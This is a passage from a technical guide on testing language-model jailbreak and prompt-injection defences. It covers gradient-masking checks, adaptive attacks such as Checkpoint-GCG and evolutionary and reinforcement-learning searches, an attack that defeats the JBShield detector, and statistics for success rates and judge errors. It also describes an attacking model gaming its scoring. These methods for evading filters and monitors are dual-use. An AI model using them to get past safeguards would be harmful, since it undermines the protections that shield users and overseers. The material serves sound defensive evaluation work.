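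Here t_r is the change that the random numbers r produce, E_r is the average over all possible draws, and the sum uses n of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can average the gradients from the n draws. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation. Random error shrinks with the square root of n, so 25 draws reduce it to a fifth of the error from one draw.

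Changing a character in a text prompt can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so gradients from different altered copies may not match position by position. An attacker can use the gradient on the unaltered prompt to propose candidate tokens, then choose among them by their average loss over altered copies. Athalye and colleagues make a similar substitution when an image defence has a step with no useful gradient. They run the real step forwards, then compute the gradient using a smooth function that behaves similarly, often one that leaves the image unchanged.

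SmoothLLM's majority vote changes how robust the suffix has to be. Suppose the system makes 11 randomly altered copies of the prompt, and each independently has a 40% chance of producing a harmful answer. A majority of the copies will then produce one about 25% of the time. If the chance per copy is 60%, this rises to about 75%, and at 80% it is nearly 99%. Voting therefore helps the defender against a fragile suffix, but it helps the attacker if the suffix works on more than half of the copies on average.

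Ten draws per candidate would raise the 256,000 model runs of a standard GCG search to 2.56 million. This takes a lot of compute but is possible on the attacker's own machines. Carlini and colleagues note that a moderate number of draws is often enough even when the number of possible changes is astronomically large. They recommend first running the attack with the random numbers held fixed. If it still fails, the cause is something other than randomness, probably a fault in the attack.

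One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined hid random parts of each picture and reconstructed them. An attack that did not average gradients left accuracy at 35%, while averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced it to 15%.

Averaging doesn't help much if the objective is wrong. Another of the thirteen defences added noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed suspiciously. Its inventors had averaged over the noise when they attacked it, but their attack still pushed the classifier towards extreme confidence, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to match the scores of an ordinary picture from another class, which cut the detection rate from 71.4% to 17%. When they also averaged this new objective over the noise, the rate fell to zero.

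### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Random changes are one of the three causes of misleading gradients in published defences that Athalye and colleagues found. In the second, a step such as rounding has no gradient, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong. In the third, the defence passes the input through so many layers that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. In all three cases, an attacker who repairs or avoids the gradient can still find the harmful inputs.

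Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. When they changed an image by at most 0.1%, the loss stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. A gradient measured on a flat stretch gives no information about the next jump, so they averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image to recover the general direction in which the loss increased. For a network that combined this defence with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked images fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done better, so adding the defence weakened the network.

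Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. The right-hand column below suggests what each might look like in a jailbreak test.

| Sign in image tests | Possible counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | A suffix from the first few steps works better than one from step 500 |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Random search or plain rewriting succeeds where GCG fails |
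| An attack with no limit on changes stays below 100% | The attacker may set the embeddings to any values and still fails |
| Random sampling finds inputs that gradient attacks miss | Untuned random suffixes work on requests where tuned ones fail |
| A looser limit doesn't raise the success rate | A 100-token suffix does no better than a 20-token one |

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, this is weaker evidence of gradient masking in a language model than in an image classifier. The gradient is only a rough guide to token replacements even on an undefended model, so a good rewriting attack may beat GCG without any masking. A more useful test compares both attacks with and without the defence. If GCG does about as well as rewriting on the undefended model but much worse than rewriting on the defended one, the defence is probably masking the gradient.

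Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the loss at each step, since a loss that stays flat or jumps about shows that the search is not making progress. They advise running a new attack on a system known to be weak as well. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

A defence can pass all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks and still depend on masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied one such defence, which adds random noise inside an image classifier. In one of their tests, an ordinary gradient attack left the plain network with 50.9% accuracy and the noisy one with 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the plain network's. Athalye and colleagues had said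 their list might be incomplete, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

### More steps or a better start

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. If it does, the search had not finished. They note that almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, and mention an image defence that took a million. But a search can also get stuck on a poor suffix, in which case doubling the steps changes nothing.

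Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, show how much the starting point can matter. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and it differs from a jailbreak because the user is a victim. Standard GCG, which starts from a row of exclamation marks, made Llama-3-8B with SecAlign obey the hidden instruction in 6% of 50 cases. Running it for as many steps as the new method used in total barely helped.

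The new method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses checkpoints, the versions of the model that developers save during training. The earliest is close to the undefended model, so GCG can find a working suffix fairly easily. That suffix becomes the starting point for an attack on the next checkpoint, and so on until the search reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so each suffix needs only modest changes. The method succeeded in up to 96% of cases against models defended with SecAlign and up to 100% against those defended with StruQ.

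On a second collection of 20 cases, each with a different hidden instruction, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, compared with 15% for standard GCG with the same number of steps. Suffixes that worked already existed, but the search did not reach them from the usual starting point.

Outsiders rarely have a developer's checkpoints, but they may be able to imitate them. If the original weights θ₀ and the defended weights θ₁ are both public, an attacker can mix them:

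θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ₁.

Yang and colleagues made 51 such models, with t running from 0 to 1, and attacked them in order. The final suffix worked on the real defended model in 18 of 20 cases, after about 1,200 steps on average. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Some developers publish a model both before and after safety training, so a tester could try the same method on jailbreaks. It might work less well there, because Yang and colleagues only needed the model to begin its answer with particular words, while a jailbreak has to produce a complete harmful answer.

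### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on language models. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a public competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they used only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

Only two of the twelve tested jailbreak defences, and the other ten concerned prompt injection. The table gives the main automated results, with the attack used for each given in brackets.

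| Defence | Family | Problem tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Safety prompt | Jailbreak | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 99% (evolutionary) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95% (evolutionary) |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
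| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% (evolutionary) |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% (evolutionary) |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% (evolutionary) |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% (evolutionary) |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% (evolutionary) |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
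| MELON | Secret test | Prompt injection | 95% (evolutionary, full knowledge) |

The results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The underlying model affected the results considerably. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 71% with MELON, and 49% with PIGuard. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

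Testing with only a fixed attack would have made some of these defences look perfect. A standard template never got past PIGuard or MELON on Gemini, but the evolutionary search got past them in 71% and 89% of cases respectively.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences but ran gradient search only on RPO, so their study offers limited evidence about an attacker with gradient access. RPO adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks. The standard GCG recipe still reached a 96% success rate against it. This shows that an ordinary gradient search can beat an optimised safety prompt, but not how well it would have done against the other eleven defences. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods.

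The reinforcement-learning attacks are still relevant to single-turn jailbreaks because each trial was a separate piece of text. The attacking model proposed a prompt, received the answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per request. Its weights changed as it learned what worked. For the two jailbreak defences, the score combined the probability of the harmful target text with a HarmBench classifier's rating, so the attack needed access to probabilities as well as text.

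The attacking model also received the methods section of each defence's paper, so it had some of the information a human tester would use to adapt an attack. It sometimes exploited the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, it repeated the target text many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

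The results on MELON show most clearly how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions on a dummy summarising task as on the real one. Without a description of this design, the search still found texts that happened to trigger the harmful action only in the real run. With the description, it quickly found a conditional instruction, which tells the model to take the harmful action during the user's task but not when summarising. The success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

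### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield monitors a model's internal states for two signals, one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and one that distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Its detector blocks a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. The original paper reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even for a version of GCG modified to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. But the paper did not describe the modified loss in detail, and no code for that test was public.

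*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of this detector. An attack that suppressed the model's refusals but ignored the detector worked on only 6 of 100 requests, because the detector caught nearly all the others. The researchers then tried lowering the two signals directly, with different weights.

Putting all the weight on the jailbreak signal got every prompt past the detector within a few steps but produced no harmful answers. Equal weights of 1 broke 14 requests, and putting all the weight on the harmfulness signal broke 47. The detector needs both signals to block a prompt, so an attacker only has to lower one. Trying to lower both is counterproductive because lowering one tends to raise the other.

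The final attack, JB-GCG, combines refusal suppression with the square of the harmfulness signal. Squaring weakens the pressure on this signal as the signal approaches zero, so the search can focus on suppressing refusals. The paper reports an ASR of 53.4%, but this is a share of the 88 suffixes the search produced. The attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests, the same number as the simpler attack on the harmfulness signal alone. The extra term therefore did not increase the number of successes in this comparison. Either result refutes the original claim of 0% ASR.

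JBShield can also alter the model's internal states when it detects a signal. With this on, JB-GCG still succeeded on 27 requests. The attack succeeded on between 38 and 59 requests when rerun against detectors recalibrated with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind. The weakness is therefore in the rule that both signals must be high, and better calibration doesn't fix it.

The paper proposes a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the model's internal states point in the direction associated with refusal, at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. RTV compares these with the typical patterns for harmless and for plainly harmful requests, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It detected all 164 JB-GCG prompts in the test at a threshold meant to flag 5% of prompts that are not jailbreaks, and 81% at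 a threshold meant to flag 1%.

JB-GCG was not designed to evade RTV, so this result is weak evidence that RTV is robust. The researchers therefore built two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the new detector, and the better one succeeded on 7% of requests. They attribute the low rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and evading the detector, since suppressing refusal pushes the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the test has several weaknesses.

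The most serious problem is in the printed loss. It adds the term λ/(d² + ε), where d is the distance from the harmless pattern and ε is a tiny constant. This term is largest when the prompt looks harmless, so minimising it would push the prompt away from the harmless pattern, although the paper describes the opposite. It may be a misprint, since the printed formula for an earlier attack also has signs that contradict its description. But in a pilot on 20 requests, the smallest of five values of λ worked best, which would also happen if the term were hindering the attack. The researchers promised to release their code only after review, so readers could not check which formula they had run. Even if the formula is only misprinted, a value of λ below the range they tried might have worked better.

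The search also had little room to improve, averaging 514.5 steps with a limit of 600, compared with about 40 for JB-GCG against JBShield. Successful runs averaged only 181 steps, which the paper takes as a sign that the remaining requests have no solution. Doubling the limit would have tested this, as would a better starting point, such as a suffix that had beaten a more lenient version of RTV.

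PAIR's results are also a possible sign of gradient masking. PAIR rewrites requests in ordinary language without using gradients, and it got 21 of 50 prompts past RTV. That figure doesn't measure how many also produced harmful answers. But passing the detector was the hardest part for the tailored gradient attack, which succeeded at it much less often than PAIR. The 7% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights can achieve against RTV.

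## Counting successes

After an attack finishes, the tester has a prompt for each harmful request and one or more answers to each prompt. To turn these into a success rate, the tester has to choose how many answers to draw, who judges them and which requests to include. Any of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points.

### Several answers to one prompt

Unless the temperature is 0, a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. To measure this, the tester records m answers to the same prompt and finds that k of them are harmful. An attacker who draws n answers then gets at least one harmful answer with an estimated probability of

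1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of n recorded answers that contain no harmful one. With 500 recorded answers, 5 of them harmful, the formula gives 1% for one draw and about 67% for a hundred.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimator to AI research to measure how often at least one of several computer programs written by a model passes its tests. A simpler method estimates the chance of success per answer as p = k/m and calculates 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives 63% in the example above, but the method's estimates are too low on average.

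For example, suppose the true chance of a harmful answer is 50%, so an attacker with two draws succeeds 75% of the time, and the tester records only two answers. On average, a quarter of such tests will have no harmful answers, half will have one and a quarter will have two. The simpler method estimates the attacker's success rate as 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, which averages 62.5% across all tests. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%, the true rate.

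According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula should be used only when the answers are independent draws for the same prompt and m is reasonably large relative to n. If a tester records 50 answers, finds one harmful, and estimates the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 draws, the formula returns 100% because of that single answer.

Jailbreak tests violate the first condition when they pool answers to different prompts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* pooled the last 512 answers from a GCG run that drew 50 at each step, so the pool covered the suffixes from about ten steps. The result describes an attacker who picks one of those suffixes at random, and an attacker who submits the best one should do better.

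A strict attacker submits one prompt and reads one answer, so n is 1 and the estimate is k/m. The figure for a hundred draws fits a service with many users. If a hundred people try the same published prompt, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer. This is the right figure when one harmful answer is enough to do the damage, as with instructions that anyone can copy. If the harm grows with every answer, as with fraudulent letters, the expected number of harmful answers matters more, which here is one per hundred attempts.

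The success rate for a whole test is the average of these estimates over all requests. Two models with the same average for one draw can have different averages for many draws. Suppose one model always answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another has a 10% chance of answering each of the 100 on each draw. Both have an ASR of 10% with one draw. With 50 draws, the first model's ASR stays at 10% and the second's rises above 99%.

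### Comparisons that mix one draw with many

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes published comparisons that don't account for how many answers each method gets. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama-2-13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 8 answers to each request at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model chose the one that looked most harmful. GCG got one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 draws about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

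When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. A small chance per answer makes at least one success in 49 answers much more likely, even though it barely changes the single-answer rate.

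They also sampled 50 answers from Llama-2-7B, at temperature 2.0, for each of 160 unmodified requests. The judge labelled at least one answer harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Any attack that draws many answers should therefore have to beat repeated sampling of the unmodified request.

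The 83% is probably also partly due to the requests. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests to break providers' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. Answering such requests raises the ASR even though the model has done nothing wrong, so testers need to check the list of requests before counting successes.

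### What a search step costs

Drawing more answers costs computation, and so does searching for a better prompt. A fair comparison gives both attackers the same total. Boreiko and colleagues use a standard approximation in which a forward pass takes 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs and a backward pass takes twice as many. For a model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Operation | Calculation | FLOPs |
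|---|---|---|
| Test one candidate prompt | 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Compute the gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| One GCG step | 512 candidates and one gradient | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Write a 256-token answer | 2 × 8 billion × 356, including reading the prompt | 5.7 × 10¹² |
| Full GCG run | 500 steps | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ |

One GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 145 answers. Less than 1% of that compute goes to the gradient, and nearly all the rest goes to testing the candidates.

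Beyer and colleagues estimate that a GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and each additional answer takes 3.8 × 10¹², so a step uses about as much compute as 90 answers. Their figures are lower mainly because software can store and reuse its work on the unchanged part of a prompt. Steps of the judge-guided version of GCG take about four times as much compute, because the model also has to generate answers during the search.

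FLOP counts leave out some of the work behind an attack. Boreiko and colleagues point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero FLOPs, and that attacks such as PRS start from templates whose development nobody has counted. FLOPs are also a poor measure of speed, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently unless the model generates many answers in parallel. Somebody also has to find the harmful answer among the others. By the same approximation, having a judge about the size of the target read every answer would roughly double the compute needed for sampling, which would still be far less than searching needs.

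### Moving computation from searching to sampling

Beyer and colleagues measured how an attacker should divide a budget between refining the prompt and sampling more answers to it. They ran five attacks, including GCG, its judge-guided version and PAIR, on four open models and the first 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step and drew many answers to each at temperature 0.7, generating more than five billion tokens. They could then calculate what an attacker would have achieved by stopping at any step and drawing any number of answers. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as harmful.

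Drawing more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points over the standard attack with the same amount of computation. In other cases, the attacker could match the standard success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Stopping the search early and drawing 100 to 200 answers matched the standard attack's harm with the least computation. It made little difference whether the attacker drew them all at the end or spread them over the search.

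The choice of n also changed which model looked safer. With computation matched for model size, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B when it drew one answer. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 73% against Gemma and 65% against Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute this reversal to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful answers.

The strict attacker gets none of these gains directly, because they depend on counting an attack as a success if any one of many answers is harmful. Whether the target uses temperature 0 also matters little to this attacker. Over all the experiments, single answers succeeded 16.4% of the time at temperature 0 and 14.1% at temperature 0.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

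During the search, the attacker can still draw many answers to each promising prompt on a private copy of the system, then submit the prompt with the highest k/m. A tester who imitates this attacker needs to draw fresh answers for the final count, because the highest k/m among hundreds of prompts is probably partly due to luck.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Let α be the true success rate with one answer per request, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the average measured rate is

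ASR = t · α + f · (1 − α).

Boreiko and colleagues provide realistic values for t and f. Two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 answers without knowing which attack or model had produced each one. The HarmBench judge flagged 82% of the harmful answers (t) and 4% of the harmless ones (f). The table below shows the measured rate these values give at different true rates. The last column gives the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

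| True success rate | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 5% | 8% | 52% |
| 20% | 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 43% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 99% |

The judge makes strong defences look weaker than they are and weak defences look stronger. It is least reliable for strong defences, where testers most need accurate results. If a defence reduces the true attack success rate to 5%, nearly half of the reported successes are false.

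If t and f are known, a tester can solve the equation for the true rate: α = (ASR − f) / (t − f). But both values depend on the judge and on the material. Of the six judges that Boreiko and colleagues checked, the best missed 6% of the harmful answers and the worst, an early version of Llama Guard, missed 52%.

The judge's error rates can also differ between two systems under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first and flags more harmless ones from the second.

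Such differences occur in practice. Models with circuit breakers often produce gibberish instead of a harmful answer, and *All you need to break LLMs* reports that two versions of Llama Guard gave this gibberish high harm scores. Another judge, Aegis, classed empty answers as successful jailbreaks. A tester using either judge could conclude that a defence had failed when it had worked. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

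A judge's false alarms do more damage when a tester draws many answers per request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags each answer with an independent probability of 4%. A tester who draws 100 answers per request would then record a success on 98% of requests. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the effect should be smaller, but a high ASR from hundreds of draws may still partly reflect the judge's errors.

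### Human labels under attack conditions

Researchers usually check a judge on a fixed set of answers, which may not resemble the strange text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large check under attack conditions. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and through four attacks. People rated the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, so code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

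The researchers checked four judges against these labels on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, and 58% of the time on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

A different threshold would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

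The paper reports 6,642 labels in most places, which matches the sum of 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from outside raters, but its list of contributions says 6,442. It also gives the split as 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The percentages are probably the mistake, because the paper says the number of answers fell with each step up the scale from 1 to 5. The top three ratings could then make up at most 60% of the total, which rules out 78% harmful.

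These labels cover only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because most attacks fail and the labellers would otherwise have spent most of their time reading obvious refusals. This selection also explains much of the gap between this result and the 92% accuracy that Boreiko and colleagues found for the same HarmBench judge, since their sample included the easy cases. "Near chance" therefore applies only to suspicious answers. The judges' accuracy over all answers would be higher, but the ASR depends on how they classify the suspicious ones.

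Because of the same choice, nobody measured the harm StrongREJECT missed, so the study can show that false alarms inflate a reported success rate but not how much missed harm lowers it.

Two smaller checks also found many false alarms. Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for single-answer attacks and 54% for runs in which it had flagged only one of many answers.

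*All you need to break LLMs* uses a stricter threshold of 0.8, and one of its authors labelled a sample of the flagged answers without knowing the attack or the defence. The largest gap in the study appeared when an attack called Inpainting faced a model with circuit breakers. This pair had only 65 flagged answers, and the author read them all. The ASR was 36.7% according to the judge and 11.7% according to the human labels, so the judge's figure was 213% too high. The rates appear to refer to the study's 60 training requests, which would mean 22 successes by the judge's labels and 7 by the author's. These counts are small, and the human labels came from only one person.

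### Correcting the count

The simplest correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. If people confirm 60% of a sample of flagged answers, a measured ASR of 20% becomes 12%. This works when each request has one answer. When a request has several flagged answers, at least one of them is more likely to be genuine. With precision q and K_z flagged answers for request z, the corrected rate over B requests is

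(1/B) · Σ_z [ 1 − (1 − q)^K_z ].

Suppose precision is 50% and three requests have 0, 1 and 5 flagged answers. The uncorrected ASR is 67%. After correction, the requests count as 0, 0.5 and 0.97, and the ASR is 49%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request for this reason. In one of its comparisons, the correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N makes many random alterations to a request and keeps the most successful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

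The correction assumes that each flagged answer has the same independent chance of being genuinely harmful. But if a judge consistently misreads answers to one request, it may flag fifty of them, and the formula will count that request as an almost certain success. The correction also doesn't add harmful answers that the judge missed. Beyer and colleagues describe their corrected rates as a conservative lower bound, but *All you need to break LLMs* correctly warns that correlated errors rule out that guarantee.

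Beyer and colleagues say they corrected the single-answer rates by multiplying them by the precision of 59%, which would reduce GCG's 32% against Llama 3.1 8B to 19%. But their corrected table gives 25%, and its other single-answer rates are also about 79% of the originals. Either the stated precision or the table must be wrong.

Another option is to keep only the requests on which judges are more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41 on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. The researchers seem to have used the same labels to choose the 41 and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new answers may be smaller. A test on these requests also leaves out the other 59, which may include the subtler kinds of harm.

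Changing the threshold also has a large effect. In *All you need to break LLMs*, GCG's success rate against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 95% to 68% when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The paper also proposes a score that averages over all thresholds and all numbers of draws. This removes the arbitrary cut-off, but the score doesn't describe any particular attacker, and the paper returns to ASR for its main results.

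A test of the strict attacker can largely avoid these difficulties, because it produces one final answer per request. With 300 requests, two people could read every answer in a few days, including the ones the judge marked as harmless. The judge is still useful during the search, which may produce too many answers for people to read.

If the test is too large for that, people can label all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 2,000 answers, and people confirm that 120 of them are harmful. They also read 300 of the 1,800 unflagged answers and find 3 harmful ones. At that rate, about 18 of the 1,800 are harmful, so the estimated total is 138 in 2,000, or 6.9%. Reading only the flagged answers would have given 6%.

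### Intervals for a success rate

Even with perfect labels, an ASR depends on which requests the testers happened to use. If an attack succeeds on a share r of N requests, a common 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, runs between

[ r + z²/2N ± z · √( r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

The 47 successes in 100 requests against JBShield give an interval from 38% to 57%. With 470 successes in 1,000 requests, the interval would be about a third as wide, from 44% to 50%.

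N must be the number of requests, even if the tester recorded many responses to each. Suppose a model always answers half of all harmful requests and always refuses the other half. Sampling 50 responses to each of 100 requests produces 5,000 responses, but the 4,900 repeats add no information about how the model treats other requests. An interval calculated with N = 5,000 would be about seven times too narrow.

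The reversed ranking of Gemma and Llama looks less secure because the intervals overlap. With one answer, Beyer and colleagues' rates of 25% and 32% have intervals of 18% to 34% and 24% to 42%, and the intervals for 50 answers also overlap. However, a second set of GCG runs in the paper shows the same reversal, from 20% for Gemma and 37% for Llama with one answer to 87% and 79% with 50. The judge-guided version of GCG succeeded 37% of the time against both models with one answer, but with 50 it reached 84% against Gemma and 68% against Llama. The number of answers sampled clearly affects the two models differently, though the order in any one comparison could be luck.

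A difference between two systems can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If testers attack both systems with the same requests, they can compare the results request by request. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 100 requests without a defence and 65 with it, so the two intervals overlap. Suppose also that 15 requests succeeded only without the defence and 5 only with it. If the defence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Publishing the result for each request lets others make this comparison, which they can't do from the two overall percentages alone.

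### When nothing succeeds

If an attack fails on all n requests, the measured ASR is zero but the true rate may not be. The upper 95% limit is the rate p at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failed attacks and no successes, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%, assuming perfect labels. If the judge misses 18% of harmful answers, the limit rises to about 1.2%, and if it misses half, to 2%.

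The same rule applies to repeated answers to one prompt. If none of 500 recorded answers is harmful, the sampling formula returns zero for any number of draws. The chance per answer could still be as high as 0.6%, and at that rate a thousand users sending the prompt once each would get six harmful answers on average.

The limit applies only to new requests of the same kind, attacked in the same way. It doesn't cover untried attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard template never got past PIGuard, but an evolutionary search succeeded 71% of the time. If the template had been tried on 3,000 cases and failed on all of them, the statistical limit would have been 0.1%. More trials of a weak attack only make the estimate of that attack's success rate more precise.

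Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attack can establish only a lower limit on a system's vulnerability, and that an upper limit requires a mathematical proof. For image classifiers, a large gap remained between the two limits, but white-box attacks still often gave a reliable estimate of robustness and could generally break an undefended model completely. Schwinn and colleagues argue that automated attacks on language models are too weak to give a reliable estimate and overestimate robustness, since skilled people still had more success.

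### Benign refusals at the same threshold

A success rate needs a benign refusal rate beside it, measured with the same settings. Boreiko and colleagues tested the adapted PRS attack against Llama-2-7B with their perplexity filter set to two different limits. At the usual limit, which passes 99.9% of ordinary eight-token windows, the attack succeeded on about 62% of the first 50 HarmBench requests. At a tighter limit, which passes only 95% of windows, it succeeded on at most about 25%.

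Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that the tighter filter might reject too many ordinary messages to be practical. On short instructions, the share of whole prompts that passed closely matched the share of windows that passed, which suggests that the tighter filter would block about one in twenty of these instructions. Quoting the 25% from the tight setting with the refusal rate from the loose one would be misleading, because no single filter produced both.

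The clearest way to compare two filters is to set their thresholds so that both refuse the same share of one set of benign messages, then keep those thresholds and measure refusals and successful attacks on new material. The attacker should repeat the search at each threshold, since a prompt tuned to pass a loose filter may fail against a strict one that another prompt would pass.

Confirming a low refusal rate takes many requests. If a system refuses none of 1,000 ordinary requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule. The invented specification given earlier uses 1,000 requests, so it could not confirm a target of 0.1%, the level Anthropic used when comparing its probes and classifiers. Confirming that target would take about 3,000 requests with no refusals, or considerably more if a few were refused.

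The choice of ordinary messages matters as much as their number. A filter for chemical weapons will rarely block a request for a recipe or a holiday plan, so a sample of everyday chats will make wrongful refusals look rare. The filter may block many more requests from chemistry students and toxicologists. Testers should report the refusal rate for such users separately, because an average over all traffic would hide it.

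## What white-box and black-box tests show when compared

With equal budgets, the best white-box attack succeeds at least as often as the best black-box attack, since an attacker with the weights can always ignore the gradients. Published tests often report a higher success rate for the black-box attack, which shows that the white-box search missed prompts that would have worked.

When a black-box attack succeeds on more requests than a white-box one, testers should credit the white-box attacker with both sets of successes. Suppose a gradient search succeeds on 30 of 100 requests, rewriting the prompts succeeds on 60, and 20 requests are on both lists. An attacker with the weights can run both searches and succeed on 70, though this takes the combined effort of both. Reporting 30% as the white-box result would make the system look safer against the stronger attacker than against the weaker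 one.

When the white-box attack succeeds more often than the black-box attack, as expected, the gap is harder to interpret. If gradient search succeeds on 60 requests and rewriting succeeds on 30, the gradients may have helped, or the rewriting may have been poor. A company therefore can't infer from the difference between the two rates how much protection it gets from keeping its weights private.

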